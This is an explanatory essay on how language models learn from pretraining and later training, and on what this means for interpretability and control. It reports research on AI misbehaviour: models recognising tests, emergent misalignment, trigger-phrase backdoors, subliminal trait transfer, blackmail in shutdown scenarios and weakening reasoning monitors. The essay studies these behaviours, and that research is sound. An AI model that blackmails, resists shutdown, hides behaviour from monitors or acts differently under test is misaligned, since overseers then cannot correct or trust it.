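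Those who think human effort has moved elsewhere can reply that Olmo's developers saved labour partly by using other people's, because DeepSeek-R1, which wrote some of the fine-tuning answers, had itself learned from human labels. Some recipes also still use human preferences directly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, has a separate RLHF stage after reinforcement learning in many environments. Meanwhile, people who might once have labelled examples now select text, write rubrics and build environments. The unpaid work of writing the text is larger still, since 5.5 trillion tokens would take about two million working years to write at 1,000 words an hour.

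Rising spending on human work does not show how much models still depend on it, because the whole AI industry has grown. Total spending could be rising while human work becomes a smaller part of the cost of each new ability. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on computing power, which would be strong evidence that human work's share is not shrinking. Nobody has published figures good enough to test whether it is. It is also hard to trace how the purchased work is used. A founder of one company that makes training environments told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how far customers used its product to produce example solutions rather than for reinforcement learning.

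On present evidence, developers still rely on human supervision, although they have moved away from labelling each task separately, which is a real change in how models learn. If developers spent less on experts while models kept improving at work that programs cannot check, that would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

The word "unsupervised" hides this difference. Lao would keep its definition but would like researchers who use the word to state which pretrained models they relied on, where their data came from and how they filtered it. One objection is that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly about words. Lao replies that if such choices are unavoidable, researchers have more reason to report them. Researchers seem to be using the word less. At CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, the share of papers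 with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4 per cent in 2021 to about 1 per cent in 2025, and more of the remaining ones relied on models that someone else had pretrained.

Next-token prediction on ordinary web pages can still fairly be called "unsupervised", if the word means only that nobody labelled the pages for that purpose. The term describes midtraining on instructions poorly, and it is misleading when applied to a finished assistant.

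## What the shift changes about understanding these models

A labelled task defined what the system was for. A developer who trained a network on film reviews marked positive or negative knew its intended function and could test it on other marked reviews. A text predictor has no list of intended functions, and the assistant built from it has only a partial one. People often call this a loss of understanding. Understanding a model can mean forecasting what it will be able to do, explaining how it does it, or knowing what its training rewarded. Labels made forecasting easier because they fixed the task in advance. They did almost nothing to explain how a network worked, and they revealed less about what it had learned than they appeared to.

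BERT's high score on the argument test described earlier is an example. The words it relied on also appeared in the test items, so the score did not reveal the problem. The labels specified the network's function and provided a matching test, but researchers still had to find out whether the network performed that function in the intended way.

### Forecasting abilities

Developers of a sentiment classifier knew in advance what task it would perform. With language models, developers can forecast the loss fairly well, but new abilities have often surprised them. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In few-shot tests of such abilities, models below a certain size did no better than guessing,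 while larger ones did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities on Wei, Tay and colleagues' list.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found that sharp jumps in all-or-nothing scores could disappear when they used smoother measures, such as the probability of each token. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right is the same and independent of the others, the scores are:

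| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Someone who looks only at the middle column will see an ability appear from almost nothing, although the model improved steadily.

All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the jumps, but knowing this doesn't make forecasting easy. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the whole-answer score is often what matters to users. To predict that score from small models, a forecaster has to know which smoother measure to follow and how it relates to the whole-answer score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also cites evidence of sudden gains on continuous measures, which all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain.

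Researchers have since looked for better predictors. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work from 2024 finding that abilities follow a model's pretraining loss more closely than its number of parameters, and often appear once the loss falls below a threshold. Researchers have also fine-tuned small models on a task, which changes the point at which the ability appears, and fitted a formula to that change.

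Whether a model learns a task also depends partly on chance. Earlier research had found that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on their starting weights, and that larger models succeed more often. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. It linked sudden improvement on a task to the moment in training when a model learns which earlier tokens to use for it. If one in ten small models and nine in ten large models succeed, the average over many models can rise smoothly with size, but a developer who can afford to train only one large model will see either success or failure.

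The order in which abilities appear is more regular. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when models reached fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the orders had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean they were identical. Tasks that combined several skills usually came after the skills themselves. The models' internal values also predicted much of the course of learning on simple, held-out combined tasks (R² between 0.68 and 0.84).

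All these forecasts concern tasks that somebody has already thought of. Predicting which new abilities will appear is much harder, as OpenAI's loss record illustrates. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity would come at the losses where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. thezvi also doubts that the link between loss and mathematics has to be causal, since many other things were improving at the same time.

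It can take a long time to find out what a trained model can do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a warning by Elhage and colleagues that people routinely discover abilities, including problematic ones, years after a large model was trained. Developers of labelled systems seldom had this problem, because they chose the ability first and then measured it. In this respect, the move away from labelled tasks did reduce developers' understanding of their models.

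### Explaining how a model works

Networks trained on labels were no easier to explain. The best-known example of a baffling neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs. A neuron is an internal unit that outputs a single number, and this one had a high output for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that early researchers found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. The labels gave a meaning, such as "cat", to the final outputs but not to the steps in between.

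One of the first clear successes came in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were positive. When they fitted a classifier to its 4,096 internal units, they found that a single unit tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on that unit sorted 92.3 per cent of the IMDB reviews correctly, close to the accuracy Dai and Le had reached by fine-tuning the whole of their next-word model. Setting the unit by hand made the model write positive or negative reviews. The model wasn't explicitly trained to develop this "sentiment neuron", but it evidently helped prediction, because the next words of a review depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. The researchers still needed labelled reviews to find the unit and work out what it meant.

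Most neurons have been harder to interpret. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each. If so, researchers should look for these combinations, and since 2023 their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder.

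A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first one's neuron values as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed pattern of neuron values, and the autoencoder gives it a strength for each piece of text. A common form of the loss is:

loss = squared error in rebuilding the neuron values + λ × the sum of the feature strengths

The second term favours descriptions with few active features. For example, two neurons might have values of 0.6 and 0.8, with three invented features available to describe them: "French" (pattern 1, 0), "law" (0, 1) and "cooking" (0.6, 0.8).

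| Description | Rebuilt values | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 0.6 and law 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Cooking 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Cooking 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Two descriptions rebuild the values perfectly, and the penalty favours the one with a single feature. If the text was a French contract, the single-feature description is wrong. The preference for few features is an assumption about how networks store concepts, and a low loss doesn't prove that assumption.

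Sparse autoencoders are also unsupervised, because they are trained to reproduce the neuron values and nobody specifies which concepts to find. A person or another model names the features afterwards, based on the texts in which they are strongest.

### From features to circuits

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features lead to one another. They replace parts of the network with a more readable stand-in made of features and run it on one prompt. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token, and draw the strongest links as a graph. In a well-known example from 2025, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A graph by itself is only a hypothesis about the original model, so it needs to be tested. When the researchers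 replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used features in a similar way to explain an odd failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement that the user meant harm came before the question. They found that features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Adjusting a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. This result is good evidence about one behaviour in a narrow setting.

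Such successes did not add up to a full account of any large model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature apparently for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Some common summary scores also fail to distinguish features a model learned from those in a network with random weights. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

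### Reading neurons again

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had been more readable than the field believed. Cammarata, who had helped to introduce the idea of superposition, now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes. On this view, a neuron's meaning often spreads into nearby territory as the network learns. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative.)

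In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found good short explanations for only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The newer figure of 90 per cent is not directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Each 2023 explanation had to account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's output, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, whereas the newer figure counts neurons with one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Much of the change therefore comes from better tools and a looser standard, not only from newer models.

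*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons more strictly in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each piece of text raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. The paper calls the effect on the model's abilities modest, but the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differed by only about 3 per cent on OpenAI's code, so the removed activations may still matter for difficult work.

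Neurons also compare well with sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that accounting for a model's behaviour takes no more active neurons than active autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model added "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Whether that counts as one concept or two depends on whether one goes by the word or by what it refers to, and any percentage of "readable" neurons depends on many such decisions.

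Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times reports that his main worry is completeness. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless in most texts but dangerous in combination with another neuron, so knowing what each neuron does falls far short of knowing everything that billions of combinations can do. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts also suggest that combinations matter, because making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons.

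Labels still help researchers use these discoveries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. The probes for truth described earlier also worked best when trained on gold labels.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a full account of a network's mechanisms to working on problems such as finding out why a model behaved badly. Another Anthropic project trains Claude to translate its activations into ordinary language. The translations are easier to read than a graph of features, but they also come from a model, so somebody has to check that they are accurate.

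### Tracing an output to its training text

Another way to explain an answer is to identify the training documents that made it more likely. Training-data attribution estimates each document's effect from the gradients described at the start. Suppose a model has two weights, and the slopes of the loss are 0.2 and −0.1 on a training document and 0.3 and 0.1 on the answer. With a step size of 0.01, training on the document changes the weights by −0.002 and +0.001. This changes the loss on the answer by 0.3 × (−0.002) + 0.1 × 0.001 = −0.0005, so the document made the answer slightly more probable. A document whose slopes had the opposite signs would have made it less probable.

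With a real model, nobody can repeat this for every document at every step of training. Methods called influence functions start from the finished model and estimate how it would differ if training had given a document slightly more weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential passages often shared words with the answer in smaller models, but were more often about the same idea in larger ones. For example, when the largest model wrote that it did not want to be shut down, science fiction about artificial intelligence was among the most influential text. Influence usually fell close to zero if a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order, which fits the finding that models trained on "Ines is Dana's parent" could not infer "Dana is Ines's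 child".

Influence was also spread over many passages, so an answer rarely has one source that a developer could point to or delete. The estimates become less reliable when the hypothetical change to the training data is large. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace uses a simpler method, searching the training text of its Olmo models for exact matches with parts of an answer. The search takes seconds and can reveal copying, but it can also return passages that didn't influence the answer and miss influential ones that share none of its wording.

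Attributing a model's behaviour to its training data was no simpler in principle for networks trained on labels, but a person could look through a few thousand labelled examples. Searching trillions of tokens requires software and access to the data. Olmo 3 is unusual because outsiders can search its training text and can also use ready-made sparse autoencoders for it on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability research.

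### Knowing what training rewarded

Next-token prediction has the simplest objective of any method in use, but what it rewards depends on the training documents. Suppose 70 per cent of the web pages containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that token, while one that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. Prediction therefore rewards the model for reproducing the mixture of truth and error. A good model can lower its loss by using clues about the kind of page it is reading, but on a page full of mistakes those clues favour "Sydney".

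A learned reward model is harder to inspect because the objective is itself a neural network. Developers can read the comparisons that trained it and the instructions they gave the labellers, and they can use it to score any answer. They can test whether it favours long answers by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether the score rises. This works only for preferences that somebody thinks to test. Labellers often disagreed about the same pair of answers, so even a reward model that learned its labels perfectly would learn a mixture of their opinions, along with the mistakes they found convincing.

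When a program checks the answer, developers can again read the objective. If a few lines of code compare the final answer with "Canberra", they know exactly which outputs earn the reward. Of the three, this is the closest to the old labelled task, because it has a stated function and a matching test. As with that task, a model can pass for the wrong reasons. If the model is asked to write code, a program that handles only the tested inputs gets the same score as one that solves the whole problem.

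| Training signal | What a developer can inspect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | The formula and the training text | Which habits lower the loss on such varied text |
| Learned reward model | The comparisons, and the score of any answer | Which properties of an answer raise its score |
| Program check | The code and the problems | How a model produces answers that pass |

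A finished assistant has usually been through all of these kinds of training, so a developer can't tell from the rewards alone which one produced a particular habit. Olmo's published recipe lets outsiders compare the model before and after each stage, which can at least show when a habit appeared.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

A sentiment classifier trained on labelled data outputs only a label, whereas reasoning models write out intermediate steps that a person or a program can check for mistakes or signs of bad intentions. This text is most informative when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, because the later steps then depend on what it wrote.

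A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a clear derivation and a garbled one that reaches the same result. The reasoning stays readable mostly because the model first trains on human text and developers limit how far later training can move it from that starting point. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still mixed languages in its reasoning, so this protection is imperfect. If developers also penalise length, training favours abbreviations that a reader may not be able to follow.

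Rewarding readable reasoning improves its language and layout, but the judge sees only the text, so a model can earn the reward with a pleasant explanation that leaves out whatever determined its answer. Rough reasoning that nobody graded may therefore be better evidence of how a model reached its answer than reasoning trained to be readable.

Recent models seem to reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The main cause may be stronger pretraining rather than outcome-only rewards, since a model with stronger pretraining may do internally what an older one had to write down. If so, written reasoning will keep getting less complete as models get better at prediction.

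Behaviour can also mislead. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but mainly because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted the internal pattern linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The correction was only partial, so the rate outside tests could differ from both figures.

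## What the shift changes about steering these models

A developer who disliked a sentiment classifier's verdicts could correct the labels and train it again. An assistant's behaviour has no single set of labels behind it. Some researchers worry that developers therefore have less control, for these reasons:

1. Most of what a model learns comes from text that nobody chose item by item.
2. The training that developers choose carefully is small by comparison.
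3. Unwanted knowledge and dispositions may therefore survive it. (A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown.)

Training on human text has benefits as well as drawbacks for steering models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, which taught them nothing about what people care about. Language models learn much about human values from human writing. Constitutional AI depends on this, because applying a principle about harm requires an understanding of what "harmless" means. The same text contains insults, dangerous technical detail and many stories about murderous machines.

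The claim about size is correct in terms of tokens or computing power, but the amount of training is a poor measure of its influence, as Olmo's large gains in following instructions showed.

Earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the conclusion some direct support. It found that fine-tuning mostly put a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning brought the hidden ones back. Several teams have therefore tried to change what a model learns in pretraining. Their results for knowledge differ sharply from their results for dispositions.

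### Marking unwanted text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used weak supervision during pretraining by labelling offensive text instead of removing it. A small classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and a program put a "good" marker before each sentence that scored below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict the text along with the markers, and was then prompted with the "good" marker when generating text.

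Suppose 50 of every 1,000 training sentences are insults, and the classifier catches 45 of them with no false positives. The other 955 sentences are marked "good", including the 5 insults it missed. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would therefore write insults 0.5 per cent of the time after a "good" marker, compared with 5 per cent after ordinary training.

In the experiment, a 124-million-parameter model trained on 3.32 billion tokens had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with markers. Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers late. In a test on leaking personal information, the model scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. Even a tenth is far more training than most developers use for fine-tuning. Early markers also gave better protection against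 hostile prompts. After ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks, the model with markers throughout leaked as much as a late-marked one did after a single round. Its score was still rising after the tenth round, so the method did not make it safe.

The model trained with markers did about as well on language tests as one trained normally, but it was worse at writing working programs. Discarding the bad text also reduced unwanted output, though in two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method. These results support the view that preventing a behaviour is easier than removing it. However, the models were tiny, and Korbak and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because they could not get it to perform competitively.

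### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that anyone could download and modify without recovering knowledge useful for biological weapons. Developers of such models cannot rely on monitoring, and a user can fine-tune away a learned refusal. The team's filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a Llama model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed.
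2. A classifier trained partly on expert labels could then review the remaining documents and rescue harmless ones.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining set. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They then tested the models on questions about virology and laboratory methods, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that did not show the possible answers together, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

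The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, fine-tunes a model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but restored none of the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

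Filtering cannot stop a model from using facts in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence, and 300 million tokens is not much for a well-funded attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good material would be harder, since the papers and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to assemble.

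Removing a whole subject also denies it to legitimate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), from Anthropic, studies a less drastic option, which confines such knowledge to modules that a developer can switch on or off.

Filtering the training data has worked less well for toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic behaviour after safety training than models trained with it. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare information, and a model may need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why Korbak and colleagues got good results by marking bad text instead of discarding it.

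### Changing how AI systems are described

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive systems. A model told that it is an AI assistant might act the way that writing portrays AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each using about 20,000 processor hours. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

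The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
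|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and they did not have to be there from the beginning. When the team added half a billion tokens of them in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training. A model given about ten times as many throughout pretraining did so 13.2 per cent of the time.

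Post-training consisted of instruction tuning and DPO. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples still made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. This improvement came with a drop of 2 to 4 points in the average score on seven ability tests. Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of bad AI behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily once a model has a clear representation of it.

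Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same synthetic documents on a stronger model, similar to o4-mini. One copy of the model received about 340 million tokens of good examples, another received about as many tokens of bad examples, and a third received neither. All three then went through reasoning training with verifiable rewards, but no safety training.

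On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. In conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad examples did best on one test of concern for people's long-term welfare. On agentic tasks, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. Training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in those documents behaved.

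This result makes it less likely that a few stories can secure good behaviour, or that stories of evil machines will make a model evil, because the effects of both kinds of story faded. Larger or more varied sets of documents, or documents added earlier in pretraining, might still have a lasting effect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can change a model's dispositions by accident, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not been told about. The training data did not mention ethics or AI. Yet the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight selected open questions, such as what it would wish for. Some of these answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI. The original GPT-4o gave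 no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same flawed answers did not make the model misaligned. Training on only 500 examples had a much weaker effect, and so did training an open Qwen model. The researchers also trained a version to give insecure answers only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It seemed misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

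One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. This could explain how the same code can teach different lessons. Suppose the odds that the writer is malicious are 1 to 99, and that a malicious writer is twice as likely as a careless one to produce each flawed answer. Ten such answers multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, to about 10 to 1. If the user requests the flawed code for a security class, both writers would supply it, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. A real model does not calculate this way, and even after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, most of its answers were harmless.

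It also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the behaviour no longer implies a bad character. Tice and colleagues list this among the best current defences. Their own documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

A careful reader could have found the flaws in the insecure-code data, but would find nothing wrong in the data used in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed anything other than numbers in the required format, and the researchers then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per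 cent before the fine-tuning. When the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 10 per cent of open questions, although the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The trait transfers only if the student starts from the same model as the teacher, or one very close to it. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not transfer the trait to a Qwen student. Putting the lists in a prompt instead of training on them did not transfer it either, so a hidden code in the numbers is an unlikely explanation.

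A single gradient step shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to love owls raises two of the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1. If the score for some number is the sum of these two weights, the teacher's score is now 0.4 higher than the student's. With a step size of 0.1, training the student to match that score raises both of its weights by 0.04. Training on only a number has therefore moved the student towards the teacher on the weights that produce the love of owls. In a model with different starting weights, the same number might depend on weights that have nothing to do with owls.

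Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a teacher is one small gradient step away from the starting point it shares with the student, a small enough step of imitation on any data either moves the student toward the teacher's trait or leaves it unchanged. The proof does not cover training over many steps, so the evidence for that case has to come from experiments.

These conditions make some uses of synthetic data riskier than others. Olmo's fine-tuning answers came largely from other companies' models, which makes this route unlikely for Olmo. The risk is higher when a company trains a new assistant on text from its own earlier one, with both built on the same base model. Filtering the text would not be enough, so the company would also have to check how the earlier assistant behaves.

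### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Small amounts of training can also improve behaviour well beyond the training examples. Tests of *agentic misalignment* place a model acting on its own in a fictional dilemma, such as reading company emails and learning that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic's safety training, almost all of it conversations, had not prepared the models to act with tools, so they reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining and acted as an AI would in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

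Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
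| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour had little effect until the answers also explained why the behaviour was right. Examples of an AI giving advice worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated checks. A model had rewritten the advice to fit Claude's constitution, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

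Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems acting admirably. This material resembled pretraining text and did not target the tests, yet a large set of it cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result with synthetic documents, but Anthropic's later training used exercises that rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Anthropic's experiment is therefore weaker evidence on whether good dispositions survive training for unrelated goals.

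Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less hopeful, arguing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* partly supports this view. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over better, but tested them on fairly small models from 2025 and a limited set of scenarios. They do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Low scores on such tests may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as they did for Sonnet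 4.5.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the worry about control. Knowledge from pretraining tends to survive later training, but dispositions are much easier to change, in both directions. Developers cannot yet predict how far a change will spread. For example, a few million tokens of advice improved behaviour in a different kind of dilemma, while 340 million tokens of stories had almost no effect on agents.

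### Limiting development by pretraining loss

If developers cannot reliably steer a more capable model, they could delay building one. In the post that published OpenAI's loss record, Pachocki proposed that leading developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set a new limit and milestone. OpenAI expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls, and models to become better at recognising tests and training.

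Loss is attractive because a developer can measure it without knowing which abilities to look for. A benchmark covers only abilities that somebody thought to test, and models soon reach its maximum score. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in efficiency. For that reason, Tenobrus of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers loss a much better basis for pacing than computing power, though perhaps not exactly the right basis. Mowshowitz supports loss as one measure among others.

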